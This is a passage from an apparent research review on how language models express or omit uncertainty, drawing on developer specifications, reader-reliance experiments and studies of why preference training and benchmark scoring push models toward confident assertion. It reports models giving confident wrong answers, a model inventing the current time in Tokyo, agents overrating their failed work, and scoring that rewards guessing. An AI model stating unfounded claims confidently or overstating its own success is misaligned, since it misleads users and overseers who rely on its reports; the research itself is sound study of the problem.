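Some of the hedges could be cut with little loss. When asked for the boiling point of water at sea level, one model added that it changes with atmospheric pressure, which the question had already largely accounted for by specifying sea level. But all three models were right to hedge heavily on the number of continents, because the count depends on the convention. Saying "it depends" is useful when the writer also states what the answer depends on.

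Removing a hedge can also turn a contested view into a flat assertion. When the student demanded a straight answer on whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it is not, then added that leaving out the qualifiers had been "misleading". This was the only one of the 900 responses in which a model criticised its own compliance in this way.

### What developers ask of their models

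OpenAI's written rules come close to the test for an informative hedge. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, advises them to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The more uncertain the model is, and the more harm an error could do, the more explicit it should be. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

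1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Two of OpenAI's examples involve MD5 hashes, which are 32-character strings calculated from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so a model can memorise it, and OpenAI treats adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault when the hash is right. The hash of "gremlin" is much less common, so OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't sure and recommend a tool for calculating it. Writing "I believe" before an invented hash still breaks the rule. This seems right, because a hash with one wrong character is useless and the user needs a way to get the correct one.

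Under OpenAI's rules, a model should also answer plainly, without "excessive qualifications", when there is no real moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should simply say yes. If asked for its opinion, it should present the answer as subjective instead of sounding unsure. It should leave out any detail that it is unsure of and that the answer doesn't need.

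OpenAI is less strict about disclaimers. On legal, medical and financial matters, it asks for a concise statement that the assistant is not a professional, a recommendation to seek qualified help, or both. Putting the same disclaimer on every legal answer would satisfy this rule. OpenAI's own medical example is better because it gives the user advice they can act on. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model explains the likely cause, then advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is "sudden, frequent, or severe".

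According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to these rules added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic takes a more general approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks for calibration as part of honesty, as Zvi Mowshowitz sets out in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Anthropic says it does so because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as these systems become more capable and influential.

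Neither company claims that its models always follow its rules. Anthropic warns in *Claude’s constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test prompts with the help of models and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. GPT-4o complied with the *Model Spec* 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, so these scores are very weak evidence of how well the models follow the rules on uncertainty.

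Developers also adjust hedging from one release to the next. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These are opposite faults, and the announcement included no figures for either.

### Why one model can hedge both too much and too little

GPT-4 Turbo had both faults. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 34% of its answers about mammograms in their 2023 results. Yet in the 2024 test by Yona, Aharoni and Geva, it didn't hedge its answers about obscure people and works, even though they were often inconsistent. The comparison is imperfect because one study counted disclaimers and the other measured hedges.

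The most likely explanation is that models learn to hedge on certain subjects more easily than they learn to hedge their own doubtful claims. A question about voting or depression contains words that identify the subject, so a model can learn to add a caveat without assessing its confidence in the answer. It may also have learned that graders reward caution on such subjects. But "Who wrote *The Dress*?" differs from "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" only in the title, and the answer for *Hamlet* needs no hedge. To hedge only the first, the model has to use information about its own confidence.

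Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. The student's factual questions were nearly all easy, so the low hedging scores for facts were mostly appropriate. A better experiment would vary subject and difficulty separately, with easy and obscure factual questions about both politics and film. If the explanation is right, models should hedge easy political facts more than obscure film facts.

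It would also mean that developers can't correct both faults by making the model hedge more or less overall. An instruction to use fewer caveats would improve the answer about tall people and sports, but the model would still name the wrong screenwriter with complete confidence. An instruction to hedge more might lead the model to add "I believe" to both the screenwriter's name and Shakespeare's.

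## What readers take a hedge to mean

A model could hedge the right claims and still mislead people, because readers disagree about how much doubt a hedge expresses. In the best-known example, American intelligence officials wrote in a March 1951 estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had assumed much lower odds.

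The board members had agreed on the sentence without noticing that they understood it differently. When Kent then asked the others what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take about 6. "Possible" would carry no odds at all, which would rule out the phrase "serious possibility". Even Kent applied the scale inconsistently. It put "probably not" at 30%, and he accepted "unlikely" as a synonym, but in his note to readers he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

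Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought writers could convey only a general sense of how likely something is. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss any exact meaning. According to a later introduction to his essay, his efforts to attach numbers to words of likelihood "did not prevail", although intelligence agencies now have official scales for doing so.

Readers agree more about the meaning of some hedges than others. A CIA survey that Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms. Even "probable" covers a fairly wide range, since most people across 13 surveys of patients put it between 60% and 90%. YouGov found that Britons rate "likely" at 6.65 out of 10 on average. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski collected numbers for 19 phrases from more than 5,000 people, and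 the answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means 40% to 50% in British intelligence reports.

An assistant that is 70% confident of a deadline can write "probably" and still mislead readers, even though the word is perfectly faithful to its confidence. One client takes it to mean 60% and calls a solicitor, while another takes it to mean 90% and doesn't. Faithfulness scores don't capture this variation between readers because they give each phrase a single value.

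Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's".

### Hedges on wrong answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. In the study, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. They could also follow its links or search the web themselves.

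One of the three groups saw no hedges. In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
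| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges. People without the AI did best, probably because nearly all of them searched the web.

On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges answered correctly 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. When the AI's wrong answer included a first-person hedge, people answered correctly 52% of the time.

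First-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of unhedged answers. The first-person group resisted 44% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33% in the impersonal group. They were also more likely to attribute the hedges to the AI's own limitations (21%, compared with 7%). So "I'm not sure" may lower trust in the whole system, while "it's not clear" mostly affects the answer it is attached to. This comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that an impersonal hedge may be better for marking one doubtful date in an otherwise reliable letter.

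Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra caution useful. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would mostly steer people away from correct answers. There was some sign of this effect in the impersonal group, where hedging a correct answer cut people's accuracy from 95% to 83%.

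### The effect of longer answers

Readers need informative hedges because they are poor at judging from an explanation whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and the questions were multiple-choice exam questions and trivia.

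With the models' ordinary explanations, readers' estimates of whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations conveyed very little of the available information about which answers were doubtful. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

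The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure", but they were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest. An assistant can therefore weaken a well-chosen hedge by following it with a long explanation.

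Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching hedges to the model's confidence by keeping only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This is a simulation, since no group of readers saw only matched hedges, but it is good evidence that readers can use informative hedges.

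The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, however. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They had only their own knowledge to rely on, whereas people in the medical experiment could search the web. A hedge seems to help most when the reader can consult a better source.

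The models in this study are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the exact gaps may not apply to current assistants. The preference for longer explanations comes from readers, though, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear as models improve.

### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include an expression of certainty. GPT-4o's expressions were weak 59% of the time in Japanese, such as "I think", and strong 80% of the time in Mandarin. These differences broadly follow how people write in the two languages.

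The frequent hedges in Japanese answers apparently don't protect Japanese readers. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left Mandarin out of this experiment because the models wrote so few weak hedges in it. Each person saw hard geography questions in English and in the other language, with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, perhaps because readers learn less from a hedge when hedging is routine.

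Rathi and colleagues then multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share that people relied on:

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a rough estimate because it multiplies error rates from exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia, and assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The difference in reliance between Japanese and English is better supported, because the same people read both languages.

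Asking readers what probability a phrase conveys isn't enough to show whether they will rely on it, because a person can rate a phrase as less certain and still rely on it. In the Edinburgh survey, Japanese readers gave lower probabilities than others for wording meant to sound highly certain, but those ratings alone don't show that they would rely on it less.

People rely even more on plain statements, which carry no expression of certainty, than on statements with words like "definitely". Leaving out such words therefore doesn't make people rely less on an assistant's answers.

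### Labels, percentages and source icons

A developer could also show a chatbot's uncertainty outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied this through interviews, a survey and a large experiment. Of the 1,000 American chatbot users surveyed, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

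In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or clearly wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day or a starting dose of the drug that was five times too high. Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

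Marking answers as high or low confidence had a small effect on how accurate people thought they were. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, so they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on their own.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on people's trust or overall impression, while correctness had a very large effect. Someone who already knows an answer is wrong doesn't need a warning, so this result doesn't show that indicators are useless. Users usually have to decide before they find out whether an answer is right. The small effects before the reveal are more discouraging, but people saw a single static screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the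 experiment can't show how indicators would affect real choices.

### Whether users want decisive answers

People often defend confident wording by saying that users prefer it. This could mean that users choose decisive answers over hedged ones, rely on them more, or benefit more from them, and the evidence differs for each claim.

The evidence on whether people dislike hedges is mixed. People who rate answers for training data tend to give hedged answers lower ratings. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the AI from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but with impersonal hedges it was 3.36. Rathi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. When Peters and colleagues asked people how best to word a research finding, far more chose "this study suggests" than a flat generalisation. Users seem to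 dislike some hedges in some settings, but the defence depends on a much stronger claim.

People rely more on confident, plain answers, which helps them only when the answers are right. The medical experiment shows the harm when they are wrong. People who saw first-person hedges liked the AI less but answered more questions correctly. A developer who chose between the two versions by how much people wanted to use them would have picked the one that led to fewer correct answers.

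Developers may also lose people's trust later if their models make confident errors. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust fell more after people learned the answer was wrong if they had seen a high-confidence indicator. Part of this drop probably reflects their higher initial trust. Still, one interviewee said a confident wrong answer would probably make them stop using AI.

Much of the conflict disappears if the model marks doubt on a single date or line, as Yona, Geva and Matias suggest. Most of the experiments above instead tested a hedge or label on a whole answer. A client who dislikes a letter full of "may" might well accept a firm letter with one date marked as uncertain.

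Studies that Warren and colleagues review give this idea some support. In one, highlighting the code that programmers would probably need to edit helped them finish faster. In another, highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Local marking may also lead readers to treat every unmarked sentence as checked. If the model flags the blurred date but misses that the contract is a deed, the flag could make the wrong time limit look more reliable.

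### Words, numbers or both

Numbers avoid the ambiguity of "likely" but can be ambiguous in other ways. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, which would give users a reason not to check it themselves. Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. In the large experiment, however, percentages earned the least trust of any indicator. Low trust isn't necessarily a fault, since the aim is for people to trust the right answers.

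Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that words convey a direction as well as a probability. "There is some chance you will win" and "It is doubtful that you will win" could both describe a 30% chance, but the first encourages a client to sue and the second discourages it. Words can also help speakers save face, which may be one reason speakers prefer them, though listeners tend to prefer numbers.

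Readers interpret a probability word more accurately when a numerical range appears next to it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) tested several formats on 924 people, using the official scale of the US intelligence agencies. When the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", people's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time, compared with 32% for words alone. Putting the ranges in a separate table or a pop-up note made no substantial difference. Attaching ranges to words doesn't remove the imprecision, though, as Dhami and Mandel also find.

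The model should also attach the number to the doubtful claim, not to the whole answer, as in "The delivery note is blurred, but it probably (about 70%) says June 2021 rather than June 2024." If the model's percentages are poorly calibrated for this kind of question, it should leave out the 70% and keep the rest.

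## How training text and human preferences favour assertion

Readers can make good use of a hedge on the right claim, but models seldom write one unless asked. This is probably due partly to the text they learn from and partly to what developers do to them afterwards.

### Text written by people who know

People mostly write about things they know or have looked up. Someone who doesn't know who directed an obscure film rarely publishes a page to say so, and nearly every page that mentions the director just gives the name. A model trained on such pages learns that a name follows the words "directed by". When it hasn't learned who directed a film, it still follows this pattern and gives a plausible name. It copies the wording of people who had checked the fact, without having checked it itself. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* similarly argues that base models,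 which have had pretraining but no post-training, rarely express doubt because they learned from authoritative text.

A base model represents doubt mostly in its probabilities rather than in words. For example, it may assign 40% probability to one director's name and spread the rest among a dozen others, but its output may still contain just one name, with no qualification.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the sources of stated confidence in models with public training data. Each model answered a trivia question and gave the probability that its answer was right. The researchers then found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability, and estimated which had more influence on the stated probability. In the 13-billion-parameter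 OLMo 2, the question-and-answer texts had more influence only 0.78 times as often as the texts about confidence. In the 7-billion-parameter version, they had more influence 1.42 times as often. The larger model may therefore have learned how people talk about confidence partly separately from the subjects they were confident about. However, the estimates are noisy, and the search would miss relevant texts that used different words.

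Training text can't be the whole explanation, because much of it contains hedges. The research articles Hyland studied had about one every 70 words. Models can also be more overconfident than people. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that five models overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. The models were about as biased as people when they were certain, but much more biased when they were less sure.

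Faithful Uncertainty Tuning trained small models to hedge using a few thousand questions, which also suggests that the tendency to assert is easy to change. Pretraining text seems to set a default, which raises the question of why post-training usually leaves it in place or strengthens it.

### How models used hedges and boosters in 2023

*Relying on the Unreliable* tried to find where overconfident wording comes from. In 2023 the researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice exam questions, each with 49 different instructions, and collected 125,244 responses. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the models to express their certainty raised it to 65%.

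Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of responses contained a booster, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained a hedge. Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of accuracy, but answers with boosters were still wrong almost half the time.

The researchers then tested how people use such wording. Participants saw a hard question about a capital city and the opening words of an answer from an AI called Marvin, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The first 25 participants relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with a booster and nearly 90% of those with no marker, but chose to look the answer up for about 90% of the hedged ones.

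Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. The first group saw boosters only on right answers and hedges only on wrong ones, and chose correctly 97% of the time. The second group saw five wrong answers with boosters in the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable for the remaining 30, but this group still chose correctly only 86% of the time. The third group saw five right answers with hedges instead, and recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than early caution, although the groups were small and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

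### Whether raters dislike hedges

To find where the boosters came from, the same researchers compared models at different stages of training. The base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 wrote more hedges than boosters, while the version trained on human preferences wrote more boosters than hedges. The base and chat versions of Llama 2 differed in the same way. This suggests that the boosters came from preference training, though the versions may have differed in other ways.

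They also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Training a language model on these scores would strongly discourage hedging.

The human preferences behind such scores were much weaker. In the four datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so a text with a hedge was chosen about 47% of the time. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. *Relying on the Unreliable* concludes that raters were biased against hedges but had no preference for boosters.

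Even this small bias may reflect a preference for correct answers rather than a dislike of hedging. In the exam test, hedged answers were wrong more often than boosted ones. If the same was true of the preference data, raters who only wanted correct answers would also have rejected more of the hedged texts. Ruling this out would require pairs of answers that are identical except for the hedge.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical paper, makes a much stronger claim about raters. It argues that they reward fluent, helpful answers and penalise admissions of doubt, so training produces models that are indifferent to truth. In one of its examples, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answers "3:47 PM", and only says that it has no access to the time when the user challenges it. DeVilling compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called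 bullshit, which differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling doesn't claim that models have intentions.

The preference data support only a weak version of this. Winning 47% of the time is a slight disadvantage, and a reward based on raters' preferences can still favour true answers when raters recognise them. DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong. It fits much better for questions that raters can't check, such as when a parcel will arrive.

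### How a small preference can grow

A slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the finished model. Developers usually train reward models with a formula that converts the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that raters prefer one of them. If raters choose "You have six years to sue" over "You probably have six years to sue" 53% of the time, the reward for the version without "probably" is higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

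Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called β sets its strength. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies the odds of the plain version over the hedged one by

exp(difference in reward / β)

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) used a β of 0.02 in one experiment. At that value, a difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the preferred version by about 400. A model that began by writing the two versions equally often would end up writing the one with "probably" about once in 400 times. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and reward models don't reproduce raters' preferences exactly, so the calculation shows only that a weak preference could be enough to have this effect.

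### Tests of reward models

Reward models tend to favour confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added an arbitrary confidence score to each answer in existing pairs of answers. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher reward to an answer with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than to the same answer with a score of 0 to 3, whether people had chosen or rejected that answer.

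They also compared two language models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied from question to question before the training but was mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

Leng and colleagues then adjusted a reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error 6.44 points lower after training with the adjusted reward model than after ordinary training, and it was slightly more accurate. Adding the same requests for confidence without adjusting the reward model worked less well. This is some of the best evidence that reward models cause overconfidence, because changing the reward model changed the language model's confidence. But preference data rarely include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models' bias towards high scores may not reflect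 raters' preferences.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how five reward models, including the one then at the top of a major ranking, score ordinary hedges. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". An ideal reward model would rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models instead ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often the models ranked it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

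The five models still had some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a blanket penalty on hedges seems to have hidden it. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction that represented hedging from the models' activations, each model tended to prefer the plain wording on questions where it could identify the right answer and the hedged wording where it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

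The direction of the bias can also vary with the training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to contain more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so hedges may not account for all of the change.

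None of this shows that a language model will pick up the bias from its reward model, and one experiment suggests that it may not. When Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with the top-ranked of the five reward models above, Llama's stated confidence did not change.

They then added a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on trivia fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which makes sense because hedges add words. But most of the increase in overconfidence probably came from the fall in accuracy.

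This is a serious problem for the simple explanation that language models stop hedging because reward models penalise hedges. It doesn't refute that explanation, because the model had already been through post-training and was confident before this round began. An earlier round may have had the effect that this one lacked. A fairer test would start from a model with no preference training.

### The loss of calibration after pretraining

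Post-training can change how confident a model is as well as how it words its answers. During pretraining, a model does best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If half of all similar texts continue with "six years" and half with "twelve", it should give each a probability of 50%. Preference training instead raises the probability of whatever scores well. If the reward model scores "six years" slightly higher because it is the more familiar answer, the language model will become more confident in it without gaining any evidence that it is correct.

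OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is the usual example of post-training harming calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that this happens even when accuracy improves.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each of five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 22,000 trivia questions before and after post-training. They counted the wrong answers to which each model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors each, and the post-trained models made 560 to 2,061. The increase was 10 to 35 times, depending on the model.

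The multiples look so large partly because the finished models also gave near-certain probabilities to many more right answers. Among answers given at least 95% probability, the share that were wrong still rose from about 3–4% to 11–26%, a large loss of reliability. The finished models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, so the way Huang and colleagues posed the questions may have suited the base models better.

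Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and less from the chat format. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the chat format, and 108 after post-training without it. Removing the format eliminated about 85% of the added errors for this model, about two thirds for Qwen3 8B, and half for Mistral 7B.

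Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran the same kind of comparison on multiple-choice questions and got a different result. Across six open models, the average calibration error was 0.06 before post-training, 0.19 after post-training without the chat format, and 0.22 after post-training with it. Most of the increase in this study therefore came from the change in the weights. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but together they suggest that both the weights and the format matter, and that their relative effects vary with the task.

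The loss isn't inevitable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained one small model on the same data in three ways. Supervised training on example answers gave an AUROC of 0.879, reinforcement learning gave 0.809, and direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, gave 0.785. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised training could repair some of the damage.

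The effect of post-training also depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning, but its confidence after reasoning was the most useful of any model compared. Claude Fable 5 is also post-trained, and its high confidence closely matched its accuracy in one 2026 test. Developers can evidently avoid or repair much of the loss of calibration, at least on some tasks.

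*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward based only on correct answers favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model states 60% or 99% confidence, so the reward does not correct a model that is already overconfident. Benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer may add an incentive to guess.

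### Confidence in its own answers

The chat format also makes models more confident in the same answer when it appears as their own, an effect Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call "ownership bias". They showed models a question with an answer already filled in, marked either as part of the user's message or as the model's own reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On multiple-choice questions, confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was marked as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

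Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had reason to give. In this experiment, though, the researchers put each of the four options in the reply in turn, including wrong ones that the model might never have chosen.

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers marked as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers marked as the user's. Models were overconfident in both cases, so marking an answer as the model's own explains only part of the overconfidence. The experiment measured the confidence that models stated after seeing an answer, so it can't explain why they leave out hedges when they first write an answer.

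Because of this bias, a client who wants to know how far to trust "six years" could paste the answer into a new conversation and ask how likely it is to be right, without mentioning where it came from. In the experiments, calibration usually improved when answers were presented as the user's own.

Agents also overrate their work on longer tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for the chance that attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks had succeeded. Of the estimates for failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%. An adversarial review of the finished work produced the best-calibrated estimates. This fits the idea that a model judges an answer better when it isn't justifying it, though the study didn't separately test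 the effect of the model having written the answer itself.

### A switch for familiar names

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found part of the mechanism that determines whether the model answers a question. One group of features, or patterns of activity, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. These features are active by default when someone asks a question, but other features suppress them when the question contains a familiar name.

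When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered basketball. It answered that it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. After the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The same error can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people wrote. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model had too little information about his work to answer correctly. However, the study traced only a few examples in one model.

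Huang and colleagues' results loosely fit this account. Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Such names may well have appeared in a model's training text without the model learning much about them, but this range of page views is very wide.

Huang and colleagues also traced how confident errors develop inside Mistral 7B by converting each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. Through the first 85% of the layers, the wrong answer had almost no lead over the alternatives. In the last layers, its lead grew to more than 4 points, and a 4-point lead makes a token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. A large final lead was inevitable because they had selected errors that ended in near-certainty. However, right answers developed in almost the same way, so this method gave no early warning of an error.

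Anthropic's account explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it writes "six years" instead of "probably six years". The account describes a switch between answering and refusing, which can't represent partial doubt, so the model would need another mechanism to turn 60% confidence into a suitable hedge.

### How far the causes can be separated

The effects of the chat format are the easiest to isolate, because a researcher can change the format without changing the model. The evidence on preference training is also fairly strong. Adjusting the reward model changed stated confidence, and Huang and colleagues cut Mistral 7B's confident errors by up to 35% by limiting how far direct preference optimisation could separate the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The evidence on training text is indirect, because nobody seems to have pretrained matched models on texts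 that differ only in how well their hedges reflect what the writers knew.

The causes also interact. When Huang and colleagues sampled more answers to the questions that had produced confident errors, 68% of the errors in finished models recurred. The usual measure treats answers that recur as having high intrinsic confidence, so stating them without a hedge counts as faithful. Removing the penalty on hedges would do little for these errors, because the model no longer has the uncertainty that a hedge should express. It could do much more for answers that still vary from sample to sample.

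A developer could test the main explanations by training two copies of one base model on preference data. The first would train on ordinary pairs of answers. The second would train on the same pairs plus some that differ only by a hedge, where the hedged version is preferred only if the answer is wrong. If the second copy still stated its doubtful answers flatly, pretraining text or instruction tuning would be the more likely cause. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their preference data, and apart from the experiments with GPT-5.2 and the coding agents, nearly all the recent evidence on causes comes from much smaller open models.

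## How scoring rules reward guessing or honest doubt

Developers also compare models by their scores on tests, and most well-known tests give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why models still produce confident falsehoods after post-training.

### Why guessing wins

Their argument has four steps:

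1. After pretraining, a model is bound to be unsure of some facts.
2. Most prominent tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Developers use scores on these tests to choose between models and training methods.
4. A model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally knowledgeable one that abstains, so developers end up choosing models that guess.

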